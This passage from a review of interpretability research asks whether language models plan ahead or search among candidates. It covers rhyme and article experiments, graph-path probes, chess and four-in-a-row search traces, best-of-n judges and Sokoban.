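Hanna and Ameisen looked inside the models using transcoders, which are separate networks that approximate the feed-forward part of each layer but use many more units (163,840 per layer here). Most of these units, called features, are zero on any given input, and each ideally responds to a single concept, which makes them easier to label than the model's own units. In the 14-billion model, features for *accountant* were active at the word "is", and they activated other features that raised the probability of *an*.

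The researchers then set these features to zero, which made models less likely to choose *an* where they had previously got it right. Multiplying the features by five made models much more likely to choose *an* where they had previously failed. Neither change had much effect when the answer was *a*, which the models favour by default. Boosting random features didn't help. The interventions also worked in the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models, so those models seem to have the beginnings of the same mechanism.

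Most of the *accountant* features' influence on the choice of *an* passes through later features that deal with the choice of article. The *accountant* features could also affect the output directly, by pointing in a direction that the unembedding matrix scores highly for *an*. Hanna and Ameisen measured this direct effect by changing the features again while holding all the other features fixed. The effects were much weaker, and boosting the features hurt as often as it helped.

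A model might also choose *an* because it has learned that *an* often follows talk of financial records. The *accountant* features also respond to accountants in ordinary text, so they might represent the topic more than a word the model is about to write. The dog example is better evidence because choosing "is" correctly requires subtracting 4 from 5, and a general association with dogs can't replace that calculation. Features for the number 1 were active in these cases, and ablating them made "is" less likely. The dog example also answers the objection that a model might treat "an accountant" as one long word, since "is 1 dog" is a much less plausible unit.

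The results put the larger Qwen-3 models at the first level, but over a distance of only a word or so. Predicting the article as well as possible would mean weighing *accountant*, *bookkeeper* and *auditor*, but the results don't show whether the models do this, because Hanna and Ameisen looked only for features of the expected noun. The mechanism also isn't general. On a Spanish version with *el* and *la*, no model got more than 60% of the *la* cases right, and interventions had little effect because few relevant features were active.

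### Couplets in Qwen-3

Looking further ahead can help a model write a rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen used Qwen-3 32B to write 985 opening lines on 43 topics, so that the other models couldn't rely on memorised poems. Qwen-3 14B completed about 60% of the couplets with a full rhyme.

Given the opening line "Fury burns where calm once stayed", the model wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". It showed little sign of planning when it began the second line. Partway through, features that respond near the end of a line became active and directed attention back to the end of the first line. This brought over features for the sounds in "-ayed", which raised the probability of "laid". When the researchers strengthened the end-of-line features earlier than usual, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two tokens ahead of time. Sometimes the models kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

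Hanna and Ameisen then suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and boosted those from a different couplet. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which meets the forward condition. The other words in the second line also changed, but this alone doesn't show that they led toward the new rhyme.

To test whether the altered second line had prepared for the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from both the original line and the altered one, then had the model complete each while still steering it toward that rhyme. If the altered line had prepared for it, the model should have found the rhyme more easily there, but it did about equally well with both. The model had information about the sound it needed, but the earlier words in the altered line did not make that sound fit any better.

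There were exceptions over short distances. In a few couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen boosted such features while models were continuing simple children's stories. Boosting the "night" feature changed "She saw a cat and started to follow it" to "She saw a cat in the night". Boosting a "dream" feature produced phrases such as "recurring dream". Larger models adapted their wording this way more often, though the effect depended on how strongly the researchers boosted the feature.

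Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn backward planning late because it is demanding and each task needs its own version. They also argue, much as habryka does, that if a model wrongly predicts *a* during pretraining, the training text still continues with *an*, so the model never has to find a noun that fits its mistake.

### Rhyme information at the line break

*Where's the Plan?* compared probing and patching more directly, using couplets and three families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters. As a check, the researchers first trained probes on general text, and these predicted the token eight positions ahead no better than guessing from token frequency. Probes at the line break in couplets predicted the rhyme far better, although it was also about eight tokens away on average. In the Gemma-3 family, the advantage of probes at the line break over probes at the next position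 grew with model size, from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter one. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, this advantage was clear only in the largest models.

In the patching experiments, the researchers took a prompt that called for one rhyme and replaced a single vector with the corresponding vector from a prompt that called for a different rhyme. They did this at every layer, either at the last word of the first line or at the line break. Each figure comes from five pairs of prompts, with 20 completions per pair.

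In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word worked well in the early layers, but its effect dropped sharply around layer 30, at about the point where patching the line break became effective. At layer 33, patching the line break redirected the rhyme in 63% of completions, with a wide 95% interval of 48% to 78% because there were only five pairs of prompts. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the last word worked at every layer, while patching the line break did almost nothing. Those models kept using the rhyme information stored at the last word, even though a probe could find it at the line break too.

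The researchers traced the transfer in Gemma-3-27B to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. At the line break, three of these heads put at least 95% of their attention on the last word of the first line. Patching any single head had no measurable effect, but patching all five redirected 46% of the rhymes. Changing only what these heads carried over from the last word redirected 57%.

This is strong evidence that Gemma-3-27B uses information stored at the line break, but weaker evidence of look-ahead in the sense of the first level. The 63% figure counts final rhymes, so it doesn't show that the model chose the earlier words in the line to lead up to them. The heads might also be passing on the sound of "fright" without the model having chosen "night". In that case, the model would store the rhyming sound as a constraint and apply it at the end of the line, without necessarily representing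 a later word.

### The same couplet, improvised

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* tested Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model, on the carrot couplet. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." At every step of this second line, the researchers looked for features that promoted a later word. Suppressing such a feature also had to remove that word, change the next word and change at least one word in between. They found no features that met these criteria. Some features responded to sounds and others to the idea of compulsion in "had to grab", and the features that promoted "habit" mattered only when the model was about to write it. The line still rhymes, so someone who saw only the couplet might well think the model had planned it.

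The same model sometimes planned when it wrote code. Of 60 short programming tasks it could solve, the researchers classified 13 as planned and 11 as improvised, and couldn't classify the rest. In one task, the program had to sort a list of pairs by their second element. When the model was choosing the comma that would introduce the sorting rule, features were already active for the "1" that appears later in the rule, where it stands for the second element. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model wrote a closing bracket instead of the comma, and the program failed its test.

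Some of the reported cases of planning are less convincing. In a task about tetrahedral numbers, which count the balls in a triangular pyramid, the correct formula is n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. The researchers traced the plan for the "2" to a feature in the first layer at the word "find" in the instructions. That word seems to come before the description of what to find, and attention can't reach later words, so a feature there could make "2" more likely in general but can hardly contain a plan for this formula. Numbers and symbols are also so common in code that a feature may promote one of them for unrelated reasons.

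### Why the results seem to disagree

Taken at face value, these studies reach different conclusions about whether language models plan. The table lists what each experiment changed and what counted as success.

| Model | Task | Where the researchers intervened | What had to change | Did it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Carrot couplet | Line break | The rhyme and the words before it | Yes |
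| Qwen-3 14B | *a* or *an* | Word before the article | The article | Yes, for *an* |
| Qwen-3 14B | Couplets | End of the first line | The rhyme | Often |
| Qwen-3 14B | Couplets | End of the first line | How well the words before it suit the rhyme | No clear effect |
| Gemma-3-27B | Couplets | Line break | The rhyme | Often |
| Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.1-70B | Couplets | Line break | The rhyme | Almost never |
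| Gemma-2-2B | Carrot couplet | Every step before the rhyme | The next word, a word in between and the rhyme | No |

Two studies agree that Qwen keeps information about the rhyme at the end of a couplet's first line. Hanna and Ameisen intervened there and reported forward planning, and *Where's the Plan?* found that changing the line's last word redirects the rhyme. Steering experiments by Maar and colleagues point to the same place for most open models of up to 30 billion parameters. *Where's the Plan?* also found that Qwen doesn't rely on the line break, but this doesn't contradict Hanna and Ameisen, who intervened at a different position. A failed patch at the line break therefore rules out only that location, and the model may still look ahead using information stored elsewhere.

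Whether a model plans also depends on the definition of planning. Qwen-3 14B plans its couplets if planning means having an early representation that affects the final rhyme, but it mostly doesn't if the words in between must also prepare for that rhyme. A study that accepted successful probes as evidence of planning would find it in far more models than a study using either of these definitions.

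Some of the disagreement, however, reflects real differences between models. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-2-2B received the same opening line, and only Haiku showed signs of choosing a rhyme in advance. Size is probably part of the reason, given the trend within the Qwen-3 family, but it can't be the whole explanation. Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice the size of Gemma-3-27B and doesn't use the line break the way Gemma-3-27B does.

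### Two plans for one program

To find evidence of comparison, researchers have to look for the options a model didn't choose.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* reports one such case from a comparison of two versions of Gemma-2-2B: the base model and a version with instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests. The base model solved all 11 of the tasks that the tuned model had improvised, but only 7 of the 13 that it had planned. On the tetrahedral numbers, the base model had active features for both the correct "2" and a minus sign, and it wrongly wrote 1 + 2(n − 1). When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, it wrote the correct formula.

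They describe these as competing plans. If the features do represent plans, the case reaches the second level, because the base model had two possible continuations available and produced one when the other was removed. As with "rabbit" and "habit", the model could have produced the stronger candidate without evaluating either, and if it did evaluate the two formulas, it did so badly.

### Correct paths that the model didn't take

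Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, looked for unused options more systematically. They trained small transformers, built like the smallest version of GPT-3, to find paths through graphs. Each graph contained two correct paths from the start to the goal and a decoy path that shared no vertices with them. In their example, the correct paths from vertex 1 to vertex 2 are 1–11–8–2 and 1–17–13–2. The model needs to write only one correct path, so the researchers could check whether its activations also contained the other.

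Instead of training a probe, they measured mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

Suppose the activations come in two equally common types, and so does the unused path. If the activation type always reveals the path type, the mutual information is 1 bit. If the two match 90% of the time, it is about 0.53 bits, and if they are unrelated, it is 0.

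Real activations contain too many numbers for anyone to count how often each combination occurs, so Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained another network to compress each set of activations into one of a limited number of codes. They compressed the paths in a similar way, then counted how often the codes occurred together. Because the result depends on the compression, they compared amounts of information within an experiment and didn't treat any single value as a score for planning.

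The table shows how much more information the activations contained about the unused correct path than about the decoy. The researchers took the activations from the prompt, before the model wrote its answer, and used only problems the model solved. Some models were trained to predict only the next token, and others to predict several upcoming tokens at each position.

| Training | Short paths: ratio | Short paths: accuracy | Long paths: ratio | Long paths: accuracy |
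|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Several tokens | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

All four ratios are above 1, so the models kept some information about a correct answer that they didn't give. This supports the second level for these small models. The information also seems to be more than a copy of the prompt, because all three paths are part of the graph and a simple copy should have contained about as much information about the decoy. The models seem to have separated the paths that reach the goal from the decoy, which doesn't reach it.

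That separation could be part of an evaluation, but it doesn't show that the model chose by comparing paths. The reversed version of the algorithm that Saparov and colleagues found would gather the vertices on both correct paths and leave out the decoy, without scoring either path as a whole. The model would still have to pick between two equally good answers, and any small difference in the final scores could decide which it picks.

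Like a successful probe, mutual information shows only a statistical connection, so the activations could contain information about the unused path that doesn't affect the output. To test for an effect, researchers could replace that information with the encoding of a path that doesn't reach the goal and see whether the model becomes less likely to write the unused answer.

The experiments also measured how far ahead the information extended. In an artificial grammar with mostly local rules, the connection between the prompt's activations and the model's later decisions fell to about a fifth of its initial strength within ten tokens. The connection lasted much longer in the path tasks. For short paths, the activations contained more information about the second of the two middle vertices than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare this to working backwards from the goal, but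 note that the second vertex may simply be less uncertain. Training on several tokens at once made no consistent difference.

### Candidates in the middle layers of Claude

Newer work on larger models shows in more detail what is active before a model writes. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) examined several Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5, with the Jacobian lens. For each layer, the researchers calculated how small changes to the residual stream affect the scores of present and later tokens, then averaged the results over 1,000 prompts. The lens uses these averages to list the words that a vector tends to make the model write, immediately or later. It can therefore detect a word that the model is using but isn't about to write, which the logit lens often misses in earlier layers.

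One experiment used the line "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the lens already showed "fight", and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers swapped the direction for "fight" with the one for "light", the line ended in "morning light". The change from "coming" to "morning" shows that the planned rhyme influenced the word before it, so this is look-ahead at the first level. This is a single example, and the visible change is only one word before the rhyme, much like the short phrases that Hanna and Ameisen found in Qwen-3.

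The lens also shows several candidates at once. In another test, the researchers asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Just before the model answered, the lens usually ranked ten possible answers in an order close to that of the final distribution, and the match improved in later layers. Replacing "soccer" with "rugby" in the activations changed the answer to "rugby". When the model silently counted the characters in a 40-character line, the lens showed "forty" together with 39, 41 and 43.

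These cases reach the second level, but they don't show that the model compares the candidates. The ranked sports could be an early form of the scores that every language model computes for its whole vocabulary. The neighbouring numbers could be a single imprecise count that covers several values.

An experiment with an explicit choice comes closer. The researchers gave the model a history of choices between A and B, ending with A, and told it that the latest outcome had made it either happy or sad. The model had to decide whether to repeat its choice or switch. The lens showed words such as "repeat" in the happy case and "switch" in the sad case, and exchanging the two reversed the model's choice. The prompt named both strategies, but only the appropriate one was strongly present. The experiment therefore shows a decision that the model uses, but a learned rule linking "happy" to "repeat"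 would be enough to produce it.

Two candidates did compete in a test with ambiguous words. The researchers took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit [country]" and replaced the country's name with a blend of two countries' embeddings. In the early layers, the activations followed the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the network, they stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly once the blend passed a certain point. The model tended to settle on one country even when the blend was nearly equal.

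The apparent selection was between interpretations of the input, and it depended mainly on how much of each country the researchers had mixed in. A sharp threshold, like a thermostat's, can produce that result without any assessment of which country would fit the sentence better.

Another example shows that a forward pass can carry out several steps without considering alternatives. Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Claude Opus 4.5 represented 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers. Patching confirmed that these intermediate results mattered at about the depths where the lens found them. A search that tried candidates in turn would also need sequential steps, but here each number follows from the one before, so there are no candidates to choose between.

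The number of candidates may also be limited. When the model read a long list of unrelated words, the lens could detect only about six of the words read so far at any comma across all the middle layers, and only one or two in any single layer. Related words could appear in much larger numbers, apparently because the model was representing their shared category. A search in the part of the activations that the lens captures might therefore handle a few unrelated options at a time, or many variations on one idea. That part never accounts for more than a tenth of the variation in the activations, so candidates could also exist elsewhere. The basic lens can name only single tokens, so it could easily miss a candidate that is a whole phrase.

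None of these experiments with Claude shows the model comparing one candidate with another, and such a comparison would be hard to detect from a list of active words. As *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* acknowledges, a readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how they are connected. Similarly, a readout of "rabbit", "habit" and "good" wouldn't show whether the model was applying "good" to "rabbit" or to "habit".

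To demonstrate the third level, researchers would need to find a separate evaluation for each candidate and show that it affects the choice. In the carrot couplet, they could look for activations that represent how well "rabbit" suits the first line, then lower that evaluation without weakening "rabbit" itself. If the model switched to "habit", it would have been using the evaluation to choose. Editing D's stored set in the small graph would be an easier test of the same kind, because researchers already know what counts as a good candidate there and where the network stores the relevant information.

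## Search outside the forward pass and why it is easier to identify

If a short program asked Claude for two versions of the carrot couplet's second line and then for a rating of each, anyone could read the ratings without looking inside the model. The same is true of all external search, although the ratings a model writes in its chain of thought may not determine its answer.

### Forms of external search

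The simplest form of search outside the forward pass is best-of-n sampling. A program sends a model the same prompt n times, sampling randomly so that the answers vary, and a judge picks one. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, generated up to 10,000 answers per problem this way. The judge, often called a verifier, can be a proof checker, a set of unit tests (short checks that run code and compare its output with the correct output), another language model, or a vote for the most common answer. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) distinguishes judges that rank the answers from judges that accept or reject each one separately. With the second kind, the program can keep sampling until an answer passes.

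Beam search compares unfinished texts by the probabilities the model gives them. In the earlier example, *an* was the most probable next token, but "a bookkeeper" was the most probable continuation. A program that always takes the most probable token writes "an accountant". A beam search that keeps two texts at each step keeps both articles and finds "a bookkeeper". The text that beam search finds is likely, but not necessarily good.

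In tree search, the program can also return to a candidate it set aside. Tree of Thoughts is a version for language models in which each branch is a step of reasoning. In *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, Sharon describes it in the terms of older search algorithms, where prompts to the model generate the possible next steps. For the carrot couplet, the program could prompt the model for three openings of the second line, prompt it again to rate how easily each could end in a rhyme, and extend the highest-rated one. If that line failed, the program would go back to another opening.

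A model can also do all of this in its chain of thought, with no program directing it. *LinTree* (Kang, Teh and Lee, 2026) treats reasoning traces as search trees flattened into a single sequence. The model extends a partial solution, abandons it if it fails, and backtracks to try another. One possible advantage over conventional search programs is that the model can take account of everything it has tried so far. Looped models and latent lookahead also take extra steps before answering, but those steps stay in the activations, so they don't count as external search.

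### A chess tree in code and in text

In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) built two tree searches around the same model, one run by code and one written out as text. They call the written version "internal" because it happens within a single call to the model, but it is external search in the sense used here because its candidates are text. "Written search" is a clearer name, and it leaves "internal search" to mean search in the activations.

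The model, called MAV, is a transformer with 2.7 billion parameters that Schultz and colleagues trained only on board games. Given a chess position as text, it lists legal moves and predicts the chance of winning after each. It learned these predictions from Stockfish, a leading chess program, which had analysed each training position for at least a second. MAV can also write out the position that results from a move, so the search doesn't need a separate chess program to track the board.

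The code runs a version of Monte Carlo tree search in which MAV both suggests moves and evaluates positions. In each round, the code calls MAV at most once, for a new position, and updates its records with MAV's best predicted value for that position. After the last round, it plays the move it has tried most often.

| Rounds of search | Estimated Elo rating | Average time per search |
|---|---|---|
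| None | 2923 | – |
| 100 | 2988 | 40 seconds |
| 250 | 3088 | 114 seconds |
| 500 | 3131 | 187 seconds |
| 1,000 | 3157 | 378 seconds |
| 2,000 | 3209 | 729 seconds |

Elo ratings measure playing strength, and a player rated 286 points higher should score about 84% against the weaker player. Schultz and colleagues caution that the ratings for MAV with search aren't accurate, because they are anchored to Stockfish's ratings in fast games, and MAV with search is far too slow for those games. The steady rise in rating with more rounds is more informative than any single rating.

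Schultz and colleagues call the version in the top row "searchless", but it also lists moves with predicted chances of winning and picks the best. Under the four-level standard, this is already a one-move-deep search with its candidates written in the text. The table therefore shows the benefit of searching further ahead.

To teach MAV to write out a search, Schultz and colleagues trained it further on a mixture of its original data and search trees in text form, which they built with Stockfish's evaluations. The prompt specifies how many moves to consider at each point and how far ahead to look. MAV then writes out the tree, passes the values from the ends of the lines back to the first moves, and gives its chosen move. On 5,980 positions, it wrote a tree of the right shape 99.6% of the time. Its rating rose with the size of the tree. In one position, it first gave its highest value to a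 move to d6, then looked one step further along its top three moves and switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move.

This shows that a model can learn to carry out a search in text within one call, but the training data contained the trees, so it isn't evidence that models pick up the method on their own.

### What researchers can check

| What to establish | Search run by code | Search in a chain of thought | Internal search |
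|---|---|---|---|
| The candidates | Read the stored text | Pick them out of the trace | Find them in activations that may not correspond to words |
| Their scores | Read the scores the code stores | Read the verdicts, if the model writes any | Find a separate evaluation for each candidate |
| The rule for choosing | Read the code | Infer it from the model's choices | Show that changing an evaluation changes the choice |
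| The number of candidates | Count them | Count the ones in the text | Estimate it from whatever a lens can detect |
| What each part contributes | Remove it and rerun the program | Cut paragraphs and rerun the model | Change activations without damaging the rest of the computation |

A search with 2,000 rounds calls MAV at most 2,000 times during those rounds, and a log could list every position the search examined. The Jacobian lens can't give a complete count like this for Claude because it captures only a small part of the activations.

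Removing part of an external search can also show that the part does harm. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) describes a coding agent that solved 32.5% of a set of real software problems with one attempt at each. When a judge model could reject the attempt, the figure dropped to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct fixes and the agent had no second attempt. Running the same test on an internal search would require switching off an evaluation and leaving everything else intact. That can be hard, as in the experiment where Gemma-2-2B wrote nonsense after losing its minus-sign features.

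Chains of thought differ most from code in the third row of the table. If a program picks the answer with the highest score, the scores in its log determined the result. But when a model writes "this move looks best" and then plays it, later forward passes chose the move. They took the written verdict as input, but their choice may have depended on something else.

### Whether the written tree decides the move

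*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this with four-in-a-row. Players take turns placing pieces on any empty cell of a 4-by-9 board, and the first to line up four wins. Chen and colleagues chose the game partly because it is probably less common in training data than chess. Their tournament included 27 models, but they could analyse the reasoning of only 14 because the others return only summaries.

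Chen and colleagues used GPT-5 to turn each of 9,696 reasoning traces into a tree, instructing it to include only moves named in the text. The first level holds the moves a model considered for itself, the second holds the replies it expected to each of them, and so on. A person transcribed 140 of the traces by hand, and GPT-5's tree matched the handmade one exactly in 75% of cases and typically differed by a single move in the rest. *ReJump* describes a related method that also records the order in which a model visits the steps of a solution, so researchers can measure how often it backtracks.

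Models that wrote larger trees won more often. When gpt-oss-120b ran at high reasoning effort instead of medium, it wrote larger trees and won more games. Chen and colleagues take this as causal evidence that more search improves play, though more reasoning could also help in other ways, such as by letting the model read the board correctly. The number of first moves a model considered predicted its win rate, but how far ahead it looked did not once that number was held constant.

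To work out how models use their trees, Chen and colleagues compared several rules for choosing a move. Each rule scores positions with the same kind of formula, which counts features such as unblocked rows of two or three pieces. The full-tree rule scores the positions at the ends of the written lines and assumes each player picks the best option available. The myopic rule scores only the position right after each first move.

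Suppose move A leads to a position worth 3, but the opponent's best reply reduces it to −5. Move B leads to a position worth 1, and the best reply reduces it to 0. The full-tree rule picks B, because 0 is better than −5. The myopic rule picks A, because 3 is better than 1.

The myopic rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule for every model tested. On turns where only one rule was right, it was the myopic rule 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. Chen and colleagues also fitted a mixture of the two rules, with a weight between 0 and 1 on the deeper positions. The best-fitting weight was close to 0 for every model. With a more general scoring formula, it was 0 for 10 of 13 models but 0.44 for gpt-oss-120b at medium effort, so deeper positions may have had some influence in that case.

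They then edited the traces of three models. They always removed the paragraphs announcing the final decision, and removing only those changed the move in at most 2.1% of turns. They also cut the paragraphs about one candidate move, restored some of them, and had the model choose again. The table shows how often the move changed.

| What they removed besides the final decision | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
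|---|---|---|---|
| Everything about the chosen move | 32.0% | 38.8% | 60.2% |
| The same, except paragraphs that mention only that move | 4.1% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| The same, except paragraphs about only that move or only the replies | 3.7% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| Everything about the rejected move with the most analysis | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

The written reasoning clearly affects the choice of move, since removing the paragraphs about the chosen move often changed the choice. Restoring only the shallowest of those paragraphs brought back the original move in at least 95% of turns. Chen and colleagues conclude that the deeper lines have a negligible effect.

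The editing experiment alone doesn't quite establish that. A paragraph that mentions only the model's own move might still contain a verdict, such as "this looks strongest", that the model reached by looking further ahead. Restoring that paragraph would bring back the result of the deeper analysis without the analysis. The comparison of rules helps, because a model that acted on its deeper lines should usually have followed the full-tree rule more closely. But that rule could also fit badly because a model evaluates distant positions in a way the formula doesn't capture. Chen and colleagues mention a similar possibility, that models respond to obvious threats instead of working back from the ends of the lines.

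In 40% to 68% of turns, the written analysis of the chosen move wasn't necessary, because the model made the same move even after all the paragraphs about that move were removed from the trace. The trace still described the board, and the forward passes that processed this description could have picked out the move again.

The last row is harder to interpret. If the model compared the moves, removing a rejected one shouldn't change its choice, because the winner is still there. If it never compared them, the removal shouldn't change the choice either. A more informative test would be to rewrite the verdict on the rejected move as favourable and check whether the model switches to that move.

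Models also make part of the choice before they begin comparing moves. For models that considered only a few moves, knowing which ones they wrote down helped a lot in predicting what they would play. Chen and colleagues infer that proposing candidates is the decisive step for these models. A model might therefore write a comparison of three moves after its forward passes have already excluded the other thirty.

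A written trace may not record all the computation behind an answer, and *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* notes evidence that activations can encode later reasoning before the model has written it. Counting the moves in a trace therefore measures how many candidates the model wrote down, which may differ from how many affected its choice. The study covers a single game, so models may use their deeper reasoning better in other domains, such as mathematics, where they can check each step.

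### Best-of-n with good and bad judges

A participant in the exchange described at the start thought scaffold search would be easy to identify, but that its power would be hard to know without understanding the model's internals. Best-of-n is a good test of that claim because the program is simple.

Let p be the probability that a single answer is correct. If the samples are independent, they are all wrong with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A perfect judge finds a correct answer whenever there is one, so:

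success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Ten samples raise the chance of success from 10% to 65% when p = 0.1, but only from 0.1% to 1% when p = 0.001. If the judge picks at random, the chance of success stays at p however many samples there are.

Most judges are somewhere in between. Iyengar gives a formula for a program that picks at random among the answers the judge accepts and fails if it accepts none. If the judge accepts correct answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability f, then:

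chance that an answer is correct and accepted: a = tp

chance that an answer is accepted: s = tp + f(1 − p)

success = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)

The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and more samples don't change it. The second is the chance that the judge accepts at least one of the n answers, which approaches 1 as n grows. The table applies the formulas to a hypothetical judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones.

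| Judge | p = 0.1, 10 samples | p = 0.1, 10,000 samples | p = 0.001, 10 samples | p = 0.001, 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 65% | Over 99.9% | 1% | Over 99.9% |
| 90% of correct, 10% of wrong | 43% | 50% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Random choice | 10% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

On the harder problem, search works extremely well with a perfect judge but is almost useless with one that is right 90% of the time, because wrong answers are so common that they make up 99% of what that judge accepts. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in real answers that human experts checked. The more attempts a problem needed before the judge accepted an answer, the more likely that answer was to be wrong.

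Stroebl and colleagues found this limit in programming tasks. They used basic unit tests to decide which programs to accept, then checked the accepted programs with more thorough tests. Even with unlimited samples, some weaker models couldn't match the accuracy of a single answer from GPT-4o. When they added a penalty for accepting a faulty program, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and it could be zero if the penalty was high enough.

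### Measuring the power of a scaffold

An outside observer can measure everything in these formulas on problems with known answers. Brown and colleagues did this for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 mathematics problems. The share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. But when a vote or a scoring model had to pick the answer, it often missed the correct ones, and the best improvement over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

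To predict these curves, researchers need to estimate p separately for each problem rather than use an average success rate. Iyengar notes that the same model solves a problem from this set 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten samples and a perfect judge would raise the success rate to 96%. The real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

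Researchers can also measure a judge easily by giving it answers they already know to be right or wrong and counting its mistakes. On another set of mathematics problems, at least six of eight judge models accepted a third of the wrong answers. Adding judges didn't help there, because they tended to make the same mistakes. But on a set of difficult science questions, using nine judge calls instead of one raised success by 4.8 percentage points with 64 samples.

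A judge's accuracy also depends on the model it is judging. Basic programming tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an older and weaker model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. A stronger model's mistakes are evidently harder to catch, so it makes sense to retest the judge after putting a new model into an existing scaffold.

Iyengar used such measurements to decide how to divide a fixed budget between samples, models and judge calls. The method uses labelled answers, typically 8 to 64 per problem, from half of the problems in a set. On the other half, its best versions came within 0.7 percentage points of the best division in hindsight. Its forecasts of success rates were less reliable, and a simple curve fitted to the early results sometimes did better.

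These results count against the participant's claim, at least for familiar tasks. Finding out how much the search helped didn't require examining a model's activations, though the code alone wouldn't have been enough, as the chess results show. A basic Monte Carlo tree search that evaluated positions by playing random moves reached an estimated rating of 805 with 100 rounds. A search with MAV proposing and evaluating moves reached 2988 with the same number of rounds. The difference comes almost entirely from how the program evaluates positions, and Schultz and colleagues measured it by having the systems play.

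The claim is much stronger for unfamiliar tasks. Iyengar's two halves came from the same set of problems, and success on one set doesn't determine p on a different kind of problem. Failures don't determine p precisely either. Brown and colleagues gave the small Pythia models 10,000 attempts at each of a set of competitive programming problems, and the models solved none. For any one problem, 10,000 failures suggest that p is below about 0.0003, but p could still be one in 100,000 rather than zero. A model with that p would almost certainly solve the problem given a million samples and a perfect judge.

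Knowing a model's internals could help predict p. Saparov and colleagues trained a model on graphs with lookaheads of up to 12. Its accuracy at 12 didn't indicate that it would fail at 20, but the algorithm they reconstructed suggested a cause. Researchers have reconstructed algorithms this fully only in small models, so this isn't a practical way to predict p for current large models, though it may become one.

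Outside measurements also can't determine how much search happens within each call. MAV's rating drops by only about 300 points without the tree search, so most of its strength comes from single short answers. As with AlphaZero's network, either stored patterns or an internal search could explain that strength, and the program would count the same number of positions in either case.

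## Testing for search from outside by varying time, difficulty and goal

MAV's chess moves alone can't show whether it searches internally. On any finite set of inputs, a lookup table, a collection of heuristics and a search can give exactly the same outputs, so behaviour alone can't prove that a model searches. The philosopher Ned Block described a more general version of this problem in "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981). He imagined a machine that stores sensible replies for every possible conversation of a limited length and looks up what to say next. It could talk like an intelligent person, but Block argued that it wouldn't be intelligent.

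One reply is that the table would often be impossibly large. Suppose the test is to pick the largest of ten numbers, each between 000 and 999. There are 10³⁰ possible lists, far too many for any network to store an answer for each. A model that succeeds on thousands of random lists must have a rule that also works on lists it has never seen. But this doesn't show what kind of rule the model has learned. It could be a circuit that compares all 45 pairs of numbers at once.

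Outside tests can still make search more or less likely. By Bayes' rule:

odds after the test = odds before × (chance of this result with search / chance without search)

Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a model searches, or odds of 1 to 4. A model that searches would pass a certain test 90% of the time, and one that uses heuristics would pass 45% of the time. A pass doubles the odds to 2 to 4, or 33%. Passing a second test with the same ratio would bring the probability to 50%, but only if passing the first doesn't make a model that uses heuristics more likely to pass the second. Often it does, so ten similar tests may provide little more evidence than one. The most useful tests are those that a model using heuristics would probably fail.

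### Extra time in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) used reinforcement learning to train a network on levels with four boxes, without giving it a model of the game or a search algorithm. The network was recurrent, so it carried activations over from one move to the next. The main version had three layers and ran them three times before each move.

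Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour. They asked whether a definition should exclude a network that had learned to imitate a planning algorithm almost perfectly. Hubinger and colleagues defined search by what happens inside a system, so their answer would depend on how the network produced the imitation. Guez and colleagues proposed three signs of planning that can be observed from outside: coping with new situations, learning from little data, and making good use of extra thinking time.

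The network did well on the first two. It solved 99% of new levels from the easiest set. When it trained on only 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels, compared with 33.5 points for a smaller version. Its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven boxes.

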